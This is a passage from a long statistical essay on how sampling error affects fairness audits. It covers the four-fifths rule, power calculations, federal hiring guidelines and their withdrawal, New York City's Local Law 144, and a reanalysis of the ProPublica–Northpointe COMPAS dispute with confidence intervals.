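Requiring both a low ratio and a significant result stops trivial gaps from being flagged, but it doesn't help detect disparities in small groups. With 20 applicants, the combined rule has the same 94% miss rate as the significance test alone.

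The verdict also depends on the starting hypothesis. Most tests treat a rule as fair until the data show otherwise, which favours the employer when the sample is small. Besse and colleagues' formal test instead starts from the hypothesis that the impact ratio is at or below the cut-off, and clears the rule only if the data reject this. Their German credit ratio of 0.77 was not significantly below 0.8, but it would not clear a rule under this test either.

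### Power and the sample an audit needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size. If the test misses such a disparity 94% of the time, its power is 6%. An auditor can calculate power before collecting data and use it to choose the sample size.

Suppose the population gap is d. Over repeated samples, the observed gap varies around d in a roughly normal distribution, and the test rejects equality when that gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, d has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above the rejection line, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The auditor therefore needs a standard error no larger than d / 2.80. Putting in the formula for the standard error of a gap and solving for n, the effective denominator in each of two equal groups,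 gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

To detect a difference between false positive rates of 20% and 25%, the auditor needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05², or about 1,090 people without the outcome in each group. If 40% of each group has the outcome, each group must include about 1,820 people in total. Detecting a gap half as large, between 20% and 22.5%, takes about 4,200 people without the outcome in each group.

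The fictional audit, with 600 people without the outcome in group A and 60 in group B, falls far short of this. If the population rates really were 20% and 30%, an audit of that size would find a statistically significant gap only 37% of the time. If group A's rate were 20%, the smallest gap it could detect with 80% power would be about 18 percentage points.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In this audit, the observed gap has to be about 12 points before the test rejects equality. If the population gap is 10 points, every significant result in the expected direction will overstate it. A reader who sees only the audits that found a significant gap will think the audited rules are worse than they are.

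The auditor has to choose the gap to use in the formula. The sensible choice is the smallest gap that would matter to the people affected. Using the gap the audit has just observed is circular, because it already contains the sampling error the calculation is meant to control.

### Simulations of fair rules

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978. In 1979, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published in *Management Science*, calculated how often the rule would miss discrimination and how often it would flag practices that were not discriminatory. It covered two and three groups over a range of true pass rates, and found that both error rates were high in many situations.

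Hiring usually has several stages, which makes the problem worse. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule*, simulated two-stage selection. Majority and minority applicants came from populations with identical characteristics, so any failure under the rule was a false alarm. The findings were consistent with some earlier management science work. In a simple calculation where 60 of 200 applicants pass the first stage and the employer then selects 30% of the remaining applicants from every group, a four-fifths check has a false alarm rate of 3% on the first stage and about 16% on the second stage alone.

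Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, ran a broader set of simulations for learning analytics, the field that builds models to predict things such as which students will drop out. They simulated data sets of 1,000 and 10,000 students, each divided into a smaller group of between 10 and 4,000 and a larger group of everyone else. The share of students with the outcome ranged from 5% to 40%. To create predictions, they flipped each student's true outcome with the same fixed probability in both groups, so the simulated classifier was equally accurate for both. They ran each combination of settings 100 times.

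In one setting, the smaller group had 10 of the 1,000 students, 30% of each group had the outcome, and the error rate was 10%. Across runs, the middle 90% of the measured gaps in false positive rates fell between −11.5 and +18.8 percentage points. An auditor who saw only one run could report bias against either group.

Three of the ten students have the outcome, so the false positive rate comes from the other seven and can only be 0%, 14%, 29% and so on. Suppose the classifier's true false positive rate is 10% for both groups. There is then a 48% chance that none of the seven receives a false positive, a 37% chance that one does, and a 15% chance that two or more do. If the larger group's measured rate is exactly 10%, the smaller group's rate is within 5 points of it only when one student receives a false positive. An auditor using a 5-point tolerance would therefore fail this classifier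 63% of the time, even though its true rates are equal.

Choi and colleagues started at ten because some studies in their field use it as the minimum size for including a group.

They found the same pattern with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. With ten people in the smaller group, a true AUC of 0.6 and an outcome share of 10%, the middle 90% of gaps ran from −0.56 to +0.40. Only one person in that group has the outcome, so the group's AUC depends entirely on where that person ranks relative to the other nine. When the outcome share was 40%, the range narrowed to between −0.23 and +0.29.

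For a more accurate model, with a true AUC of 0.9, the range at a 10% outcome share was −0.34 to +0.12. The range is lopsided because AUC cannot exceed 1, so a small group can score at most about 0.1 above the true value but can fall much further below it. Chance alone will therefore sometimes make an accurate model look seriously worse for a small group.

The limits of these ranges are rough, because only about five of the 100 runs lie beyond each one. The pattern matches the standard error formula. Choi and colleagues also report that raising the error rate did not consistently widen the gaps in false positive or false negative rates. This fits the formula too, because their error rates ran from 10% to 90%, and the standard error peaks at 50%.

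Choi and colleagues built a model to predict graduation from the records of 3,630 university students and kept 30% of the records for testing. Among students who dropped out, the model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of women and 61.6% of men. The gap is 6.3 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +15.3. The model would fail a 5-point tolerance but pass a significance test.

Neither verdict deserves much confidence. The reported shares imply that the test set contains about 210 dropouts of each sex. If the population gap were 6.3 points, a sample of that size would detect it only about 27% of the time. Reaching 80% power would require about 900 dropouts of each sex. Choi and colleagues recommend reporting how large the bias may be instead of declaring it present or absent.

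They also suggest the bootstrap for researchers who cannot collect more data. It draws new samples from the existing records to estimate how much a metric varies. The method helps measure the uncertainty but cannot reduce it.

### What the federal guidelines do with small numbers

The four-fifths rule was not meant to be used alone. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal law on job discrimination, adopted with the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission. Under the Guidelines, agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a substantially lower selection rate that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group.

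Under the same paragraph, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is "based on small numbers" and not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at the procedure's results over a longer period, or at its results for other employers who used it in the same way in similar circumstances.

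Pooling several years of records reduces false alarms, but it has limits. An employer with 20 applicants a year from a group would have 60 after three years, which would cut the false alarm rate in the earlier example from 24% to 16%. Reaching 200 applicants would take ten years, and by then the employer may have changed the test, the interviewers or the job.

EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, the agencies' official questions and answers, describes an employer that hires three of 20 male applicants and one of 10 female applicants. The selection rates are 15% for men and 10% for women, a ratio of 0.67, but the agencies regard four hires as too few to show adverse impact. A random draw of four names from the 30 would give women at most one job 59% of the time, which strongly supports the agencies' view. Every possible division of the four jobs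 also fails the four-fifths rule. Two women and two men, for example, would mean rates of 20% and 10%, a ratio of 0.5 that disadvantages the men.

In another case, the employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. The agencies would not assume adverse impact here either, and they offer a rough check: whether hiring one different person would reverse the gap. If the 19 hires were drawn at random from all 100 applicants, Black applicants would get three or fewer jobs more than 40% of the time.

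The agencies also explain that they prefer a rule of thumb to a significance test because, in a small sample, a test is unlikely to confirm even a large real difference. They therefore accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer disparities. This was reasonable because failing the four-fifths rule only supported an initial inference and a request for more information, such as evidence that the selection procedure predicted job performance. A false alarm meant some paperwork and perhaps a validation study for the employer, but it was not a finding of discrimination.

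For large samples, by contrast, the questions and answers allow a finding of adverse impact even when an employer passes the four-fifths rule. They describe a hypothetical employer who rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, so the employer passes the rule. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national figures are statistically significant and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. By the formula above, detecting this gap with 80% power takes only about 280 people from each group.

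Software developers who borrow the 0.8 cut-off often drop this flexibility. Besse and colleagues note that other authors cite 0.8 as a legal score for deciding whether an algorithm's discrimination is acceptable. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, object to using the ratio as a fairness metric for algorithms, partly because it is not a legal rule. The agencies themselves wrote that the four-fifths rule was "not intended as a legal definition". A developer who treats 0.8 as a final pass mark gets the false alarm rate of a screening device without the follow-up that made it tolerable.

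### Two or three standard deviations

Courts have often relied on significance tests instead. The usual threshold, "two or three standard deviations", comes from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county where 79% of the population was Mexican American. Of 870 people summoned over 11 years, 339 were Mexican American, while a random draw would have produced about 688 on average. The standard deviation of that count is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote in a footnote that in samples this large, a difference of more than two or three would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. It applied the same idea to hiring later that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*.

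Two and three standard deviations are very different cut-offs. If selection is random, a difference of more than two standard deviations in either direction happens about 4.6% of the time, and one of more than three happens about 0.3% of the time. In an example from DCI Consulting's (2010) paper on adverse impact analysis, an employer selects 35 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The difference is 2.4 standard deviations, so the employer fails with a cut-off of two and passes with a cut-off of three. The women's selection rate is 0.57 times the men's, far below the four-fifths cut-off.

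The consultancy warns that the test result depends on the sample size as well as the size of the disparity. At the same rates, the difference would be 1.1 standard deviations with 20 people of each sex and 7.5 with 1,000 of each. In the earlier example of 20 applicants and a 30% comparison rate, selecting nobody would be only 2.9 standard deviations below expectation, so no shortfall could reach a threshold of three. The normal approximation is also unreliable at that size. For small samples, the federal office that oversees government contractors uses Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible ways of distributing the selections among the applicants.

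A small sample can help defeat a discrimination claim in court. *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim*, by the employment law firm Constangy, describes a case in which a man argued that a promotion process with subjective interview scoring disadvantaged men. The judge found the statistical evidence insufficient, partly because the sample was relatively small. The ruling means that the man had not proved his case, but it does not establish that the process was fair.

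In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the federal appeals court in Boston considered a hair test for drugs that nearly all police officers of both races passed. The impact ratio was therefore close to 1, but over several years of records the difference was statistically significant. The court held that the officers did not also have to show that the difference was practically significant. An employer's result under the four-fifths rule can therefore differ from its result in court, in either direction, depending largely on how many people it has tested.

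### The federal position in late 2026

The Guidelines apply the law of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that falls more harshly on one group. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. The person suing first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, and this is the step that uses statistics. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

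EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), a technical assistance document, applied this framework to assessing adverse impact in selection tools that use AI. But the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion issued on June 9, declares the Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that liability based on unequal results alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Under its reading, employers need only a rational business purpose for a practice, and disparate impact serves only to uncover likely intentional discrimination.

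Part of this argument is about false alarms. According to the opinion, virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group. If that is right, any employer with enough applicants will eventually fail a pure significance test, and employers who fear failing have a reason to adjust their numbers by race. The Guidelines already partly addressed this problem, since under them a small difference counts only if it is practically as well as statistically significant.

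Former EEOC leaders have disputed the opinion's legal reasoning. According to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, a summary of their response by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They also argue that the Supreme Court, in decisions over many years, has treated the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact as compatible. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) makes a practical case for keeping the doctrine and calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing means of holding automated hiring systems to account.

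The government is now withdrawing the Guidelines in stages. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for hiring federal employees, removed them from its regulations on July 31. The EEOC has sent its own proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Its regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued the rule when the National Law Review reported these dates. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports that the commission also voted in October 2026 to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal histories. The agencies' own example of a small but important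 gap concerned such applicants.

Withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal Title VII, and workers could still sue under its 1991 disparate-impact provisions. Even under the Justice Department opinion, statistics can be one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. Courts would still have to decide what a gap in a small sample can prove, but without official guidance for employers on how to treat small numbers. In *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) suggested the four-fifths rule and significance testing as topics for a future revision, which the agencies never made.

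### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City regulates automated hiring independently of the federal Guidelines. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. Auditors report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool produces scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, auditors compare the share of each category that scores above the median.

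The law sets no passing ratio, so an audit under it does not produce a verdict. Readers who know the four-fifths rule can easily reach one by comparing the ratios with 0.8, but the law does not require the audit to report a confidence interval or a significance test. Reporting so many ratios also makes it more likely that at least one will fall below 0.8 by chance.

Under the city's rules, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still include the category's selection or scoring rate, the number of applicants in it and the reason for excluding it. Similarly, the federal Guidelines require annual checks only for groups that make up at least 2% of the labour force or the relevant workforce.

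A percentage is the wrong kind of threshold for deciding which categories to leave out, because sampling error depends on the number of people in a category and hardly at all on its share of the data. If the true selection rate were 30%, the measured rate for a category of 1,900 people would have a standard error of about 1 point, yet the auditor could leave that category out of an audit of 100,000 records. In an audit of 500 records, the auditor would have to include a category of ten people, whose rate would have a standard error of 14 points.

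## What the COMPAS data show once sampling error is counted

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, gives defendants risk scores from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest). Its maker, Northpointe, calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer the COMPAS questionnaire, and judges use the resulting scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

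ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (May 2016) argued that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe published a report that July that used the same records and found no bias. The company, renamed Equivant in 2017, "unequivocally rejects" ProPublica's conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. The records cover thousands of people, so sampling error is far smaller here than in an audit of 20 job applicants. ProPublica's main finding easily holds when that error is counted, but Northpointe's is much less secure.

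### The Broward County records

ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were assessed before trial and searched about 80,000 criminal records for new offences. It matched people to records by name and date of birth, which produced some wrong matches. A person counted as having reoffended if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing did not count.

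In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder published in September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected to this choice of people because Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases were decided, not for defendants awaiting trial. ProPublica answered similar complaints by saying that Broward County mostly uses the score before trial. That is a good reason to audit the score on defendants awaiting trial, though the results may not carry over to people on probation.

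To calculate error rates, ProPublica kept the 7,214 people with two full years of follow-up. The sheriff's office recorded 6,150 of them as black or white. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, both interest supervision agencies more than low scores do. In the table below, a flag means a score of 5 or above.

| | Score 1–4 | Score 5–10 | Total |
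|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants who reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| All black defendants | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |
| White defendants who did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants who reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| All white defendants | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

### An interval for each gap

ProPublica printed the rates without confidence intervals. The intervals below are our arithmetic, using the large-sample formula for the standard error of a gap.

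| Metric | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4, higher for black defendants | 18.2 to 24.5 |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 19.7, higher for white defendants | 16.0 to 23.5 |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8, higher for black defendants | −0.03 to 7.7 |
| Negative predictive value | 65.0% | 71.2% | 6.1, higher for white defendants | 2.9 to 9.4 |

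All four standard errors are between 1.6 and 2.0 points, so the verdicts differ because the gaps differ in size. The false positive gap is 13 standard errors from zero and the false negative gap is 10, so sampling error cannot explain either. Dependence between records could make the variance larger than the formula gives, but it would have to be about 28 times larger before the interval for the false negative gap reached zero.

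The gap in positive predictive values (PPV) is the borderline case, with a p-value of about 0.052. Its confidence interval extends past zero by only 0.03 percentage points, so changing one record can reverse the verdict. The other end of the interval is 7.7 points, which would fail a 5-point tolerance. The data are therefore consistent with equal PPVs for both groups as well as with a gap larger than many auditors would accept.

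The gap in negative predictive value (NPV) is statistically clear. Among defendants with low scores, 35.0% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 28.8% of white defendants (p ≈ 0.0002). This counts against Northpointe, whose definition of predictive parity covers both positive and negative predictive values, but it does not support ProPublica's complaint. Black defendants reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label, whether low or high risk, so by this measure the scores, if anything, understated their risk relative to that of white defendants.

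Northpointe and Flores and colleagues both objected that grouping medium scores with high ones inflates the false positive rate. ProPublica repeated the comparison with only high scores counted as flags, and found false positive rates of 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. It called this disparity "starker". The ratio of the two rates does rise, from about two to three, but the gap in percentage points falls by about half. Whether the new cut-off makes the disparity worse or better therefore depends on which measure is used.

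Flores and colleagues published counts for the higher cut-off, from a slightly smaller set of defendants. Both error-rate gaps remain at this cut-off. The false positive gap is 9.2 points, with an interval of 7.1 to 11.3, and the false negative gap is 18.5 points, with an interval of 14.9 to 22.0. The PPV gap shrinks to 2.4 points, but its interval widens to between −4.2 and +8.9 because only 223 white defendants had high scores. The evidence for parity in PPV is therefore weaker than at the lower cut-off, even though the gap is smaller.

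### Opposite conclusions from similar p-values

ProPublica also asked whether a high score separates likely reoffenders from others equally well in both groups. It used a Cox model, which compares how quickly people in different categories reoffend and can include people with less than two years of follow-up. High-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring ones, and the ratio among black defendants was 2.99.

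The model's interaction term tests whether these two ratios differ by more than chance would explain. Its p-value was 0.0574 for high scores and 0.0578 for medium scores. ProPublica called the result for high scores "almost statistically significant", then concluded that the score performed differently among racial groups. When the same test on the violence score gave a p-value further from the significance threshold, ProPublica reported no significant difference.

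Flores and colleagues objected strongly to the first conclusion. They wrote that a p-value of 0.0578 misses the usual 0.05 threshold, and that ProPublica should have used a much stricter one, such as 0.001, because it had more than 10,000 defendants and trivial differences become statistically significant in large samples. They thought it would have been better still to report effect sizes with confidence intervals.

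The last suggestion is the most useful. ProPublica's published coefficient and standard error give a ratio for black defendants that is 0.83 times the ratio for white defendants, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 1.01. A difference of that size would not be trivial, but the estimate is imprecise. A stricter significance level would hide that imprecision just as ProPublica's looser one did.

Northpointe made the opposite mistake when it argued mainly that 63% and 59% are close enough to show predictive parity. Yet in an appendix to its report, it divided the white values by the black values and got ratios of 0.939 for PPV (interval 0.880 to 1.00) and 1.09 for NPV (interval 1.04 to 1.15). Some of the appendix's ratio labels are swapped, but the correct labels can be worked out from the counts, since 505/854 divided by 1,369/2,174 is 0.939, and 1,139/1,600 divided by 990/1,522 is 1.09.

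The interval for NPV excludes equality. The interval for PPV barely includes it, with an upper limit of 1.0015, which rounds to 1.00. Neither result can establish parity, which would require an equivalence test.

The two sides therefore drew opposite conclusions from evidence of nearly the same strength. ProPublica took a p-value of 0.057 as proof that the score worked differently for black and white defendants, while Northpointe saw parity in a gap with a p-value of 0.052. ProPublica accepted Northpointe's reading of that gap, saying in its general reply to the company that the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, about 60%, is "the same" for both groups.

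### The same dispute with 872 fewer people

Flores and colleagues used the data file from ProPublica's regressions. That file excludes people with incomplete case information and contains 5,278 black and white defendants, 872 fewer than the error-rate table. The false positive and false negative gaps hardly change, at 20.3 and 21.2 points. The PPV gap grows from 3.8 points to 5.5, with an interval of 1.2 to 9.7 and a p-value of about 0.012.

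The result just missed significance in the larger set but is clearly significant in the smaller one. Flores and colleagues reported the counts that show this but did not test the gap. They concluded from other tests that COMPAS was free of predictive bias.

Hamilton (2019), in the law review article *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, did test the gaps for significance. She faults Northpointe for not reporting whether its differences were statistically significant, and reports p-values below 0.01 for the PPV gap and below 0.0001 for the NPV gap. Her published selection rates, 58% and 33%, match the smaller set of defendants. Standard two-sided tests on those counts give p-values of about 0.01 and 0.0005, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than she reports, but both gaps are still significant at the 0.05 level. Hamilton reads the NPV gap as a disparate impact on black defendants. This is hard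 to accept, because their lower NPV means that a larger share of the black defendants labelled low risk went on to reoffend.

Chouldechova plotted each group's PPV with 95% error bars and concluded, as Northpointe had, that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity at the usual cut-offs. Error bars are a poor way to judge a gap because they can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. In the smaller set, the intervals are 62.8% to 67.1% for black defendants and 55.8% to 63.1% for white defendants, but a direct test of the gap gives a p-value of about 0.012.

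Part of the PPV gap comes from combining two categories. The next table splits the smaller set by Northpointe's three labels, using the counts from Flores and colleagues.

| Label | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 473 of 1,346 (35.1%) | 408 of 1,407 (29.0%) | 6.1 | 2.7 to 9.6 |
| Medium (5–7) | 554 of 984 (56.3%) | 252 of 473 (53.3%) | 3.0 | −2.4 to 8.5 |
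| High (8–10) | 634 of 845 (75.0%) | 162 of 223 (72.6%) | 2.4 | −4.2 to 8.9 |

The gap is well below 5.5 points within both the medium and the high label. The combined gap is larger because 46% of flagged black defendants had high scores, compared with 32% of flagged white defendants, and people with high scores reoffend more often. If 46% of flagged white defendants had also had high scores, the combined gap would be about half as large.

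A score is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. Chouldechova makes the general point that a calibrated score can still miss predictive parity at a given cut-off, because the two groups' scores are distributed differently above it. More records would make the estimate of the combined gap more precise but would not remove the part that comes from this difference in distribution.

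### Regressions on race and score

Flores and colleagues argued that the proper test for bias comes from educational and psychological testing. The analyst fits a logistic regression that models the odds of reoffending using the score, then adds race. If race improves the prediction, people of different races with the same score have different chances of reoffending. The analyst then adds an interaction term to check whether each extra point of score raises the odds equally in both groups.

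Flores and colleagues found that, controlling for age and sex, the odds of reoffending were 1.09 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants with the same score. Neither this difference nor the interaction between race and score was significant. They concluded that a given score corresponds to roughly the same likelihood of reoffending regardless of race.

Hamilton ran the same kind of regression on the same number of defendants but left out age and sex. Her odds ratio of 1.14 was significant, so she reported test bias, in a direction that favours black defendants. Neither table includes intervals, but the fit statistics in each imply approximate ranges of 0.96 to 1.24 for the first ratio and 1.01 to 1.29 for the second. The two estimates are almost the same, but they received opposite verdicts because the first range includes 1 and the second starts just above it.

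Hamilton's version, which leaves out age and sex, suits a judge who sees only the score and wants to know what it means on its own. Including age and sex makes sense for a narrower question about defendants who are alike in both.

For violent reoffending, Flores and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.24 for race and call it insignificant. Their table of model fits implies a p-value of about 0.02, which is insignificant only at a stricter level than 0.05, such as the 0.001 they recommended to ProPublica. Although they had asked for effect sizes with intervals, they based their main conclusion on the result not being marked as significant.

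Their comparison of the AUC, which measures how well the score ranks people within each group, is more convincing. The AUC was 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, and a standard approximation puts the margin of error for the difference at about 0.03. The data therefore rule out any large difference in ranking ability.

A score can rank people equally well within each group and still produce different error rates. The AUC averages over every possible cut-off, and any single cut-off can put the two groups at different points on similar curves. At a cut-off of 5, the score flags 72% of black reoffenders with a false positive rate of 45%, and 52% of white reoffenders with a false positive rate of 23%. Northpointe offered similar AUCs as evidence of what it called "accuracy equity". Hamilton notes that this was inconsistent, because the AUC is calculated entirely from true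 and false positive rates, which Northpointe had dismissed when ProPublica used them.

### ProPublica's technical reply

Northpointe said that ProPublica had ignored the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white defendants. ProPublica replied that it had adjusted for this difference with a regression. The regression predicts whether a defendant receives a medium or high score, given race, age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to be scored as higher risk.

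Sampling error does not overturn this result either. The underlying odds ratio is 1.61, with an interval of 1.41 to 1.84. The 45% comes from converting that ratio for one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. Chouldechova found a similar result when she looked only at people who did not reoffend. After adjustment, black defendants had 1.72 times the odds of a false positive, with an interval of about 1.5 to 2.0.

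The meaning of the regression is more contentious. Flores and colleagues objected that it treats the score as depending on reoffending, which happens only after the score is given. ProPublica replied that it was describing who gets high scores, not predicting crime. The model is a legitimate description, but it is in effect an adjusted comparison of error rates, so it cannot be used to rebut someone who rejects error rates as a measure of bias.

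ProPublica also relied on likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), which were 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. According to the reply, this means a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. ProPublica's own table contradicts this, since 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants with higher scores.

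The error is to ignore the groups' different odds of reoffending before anyone sees a score. Those odds are 1,901 to 1,795, or 1.06, for black defendants and 966 to 1,488, or 0.65, for white defendants. A likelihood ratio shows how much a flag multiplies these odds. After a flag, the odds are 1.06 × 1.61 = 1.70 for black defendants and 0.65 × 2.23 = 1.45 for white defendants, which correspond to the 63% and 59% in the table. The flag is more informative about white defendants, but flagged black defendants still have higher odds of reoffending because their initial odds were higher.

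Two of ProPublica's other articles confuse denominators in a similar way. Its general reply states that 45% of black defendants labelled higher risk were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants. Those percentages are shares of the defendants who did not reoffend. Among defendants labelled higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants were misclassified, which reverses the order. *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, published that December, describes white defendants labelled low risk as far more likely to face new charges than black defendants with similar scores. In the counts, 29% of white defendants labelled low risk faced new charges, compared with 35% of black defendants.

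These slips do not affect the error-rate gaps, but they made it harder for readers to see that the two sides were using different denominators.

ProPublica was right on some points. COMPAS scores take only ten values, but Northpointe drew smoothed curves to show that the score performed alike in both groups. ProPublica replied that the smoothing hid differences between the groups. It also conceded that four of the 10,985 defendants in its violence analysis had overlapping time intervals, but said that removing them changed nothing.

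Northpointe also complained that the comparisons of true and false positive rates were "inconclusive". If it meant statistically inconclusive, the intervals show otherwise. ProPublica could have cited those intervals, but replied that such comparisons offered no additional insight.

### Why similar predictive values force different error rates

Northpointe argued, more fundamentally, that false positive rates are the wrong measure. They describe people who turned out not to reoffend, and a judge reading the score does not know who they are. The judge can use only the predictive value, the chance that someone with a given score will reoffend. Hamilton replies that error rates are a standard measure of accuracy, and that the company's 2017 guide to COMPAS cites similar error rates in a California county as evidence of fairness.

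Chouldechova's identity, which the fictional audit also obeyed, shows why the two measures pull apart. It takes a few lines to derive. In a group of n people with base rate p, n × p people reoffend, and the score flags all of them except the share it misses, the false negative rate (FNR). The number of true positives is therefore

TP = n × p × (1 − FNR)

The other n × (1 − p) people do not reoffend, and the score flags a share of them equal to the false positive rate (FPR):

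FP = n × (1 − p) × FPR

Dividing the second line by the first removes n:

FP / TP = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)]

The PPV gives the same ratio in another way. Of all flagged people, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives, so FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

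The derivation requires no assumptions about how COMPAS works or how the records were chosen. It uses only arithmetic on a two-by-two table, so it holds exactly in both the Broward sample and the whole population. It gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448 for black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants.

The first factor, the odds of reoffending, is 1.63 times as large for black defendants as for white defendants. If the PPVs are equal, the two groups' error rates must therefore differ.

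Making COMPAS satisfy predictive parity exactly would have widened the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica criticized. If the PPV for black defendants fell to 59.1%, the figure for white defendants, while their false negative rate stayed at 28.0%, their false positive rate would rise from 44.8% to 52.7%.

If the false positive rates were matched instead, with the PPVs still equal, the score would miss about 68% of the black defendants who reoffend (their false negative rate). Chouldechova considers this a substantial loss of accuracy, and points out that it would reduce the disparity among people who do not reoffend by creating one among people who do.

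She prefers, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ. The table uses the identity and the observed base rates to show how much they would have to differ if both groups had the false negative rate of white defendants, 47.7%.

| PPV for black defendants minus PPV for white defendants | Resulting gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 14.8 points |
| 5 points | 7.5 points |
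| 10 points | 1.3 points |
| 11.1 points | 0 |

An auditor who allows a 5-point difference in PPV can halve the conflict between equal PPV and equal error rates but cannot remove it. ProPublica reports that Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups. PPV then rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants and stayed at 59% for white defendants, a gap of 10 points. One way to equalize the error rates is to use a higher cut-off for black defendants, so that two people with the same score can receive different labels. Chouldechova told ProPublica that equal outcomes would mean having "to treat people differently".

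Three other groups of researchers reached the same conclusion in 2016 by different methods. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, for example, compared average scores among people who reoffended and among people who did not. They showed that a calibrated score can match both averages across groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

### What more records would settle

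Even unlimited data would not settle whether a fair score should equalise error rates or predictive values. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the choice depends on perspective, since the same system might be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's. A defendant who will not reoffend can reasonably care most about the chance of a false positive, whatever the score means on average to a judge.

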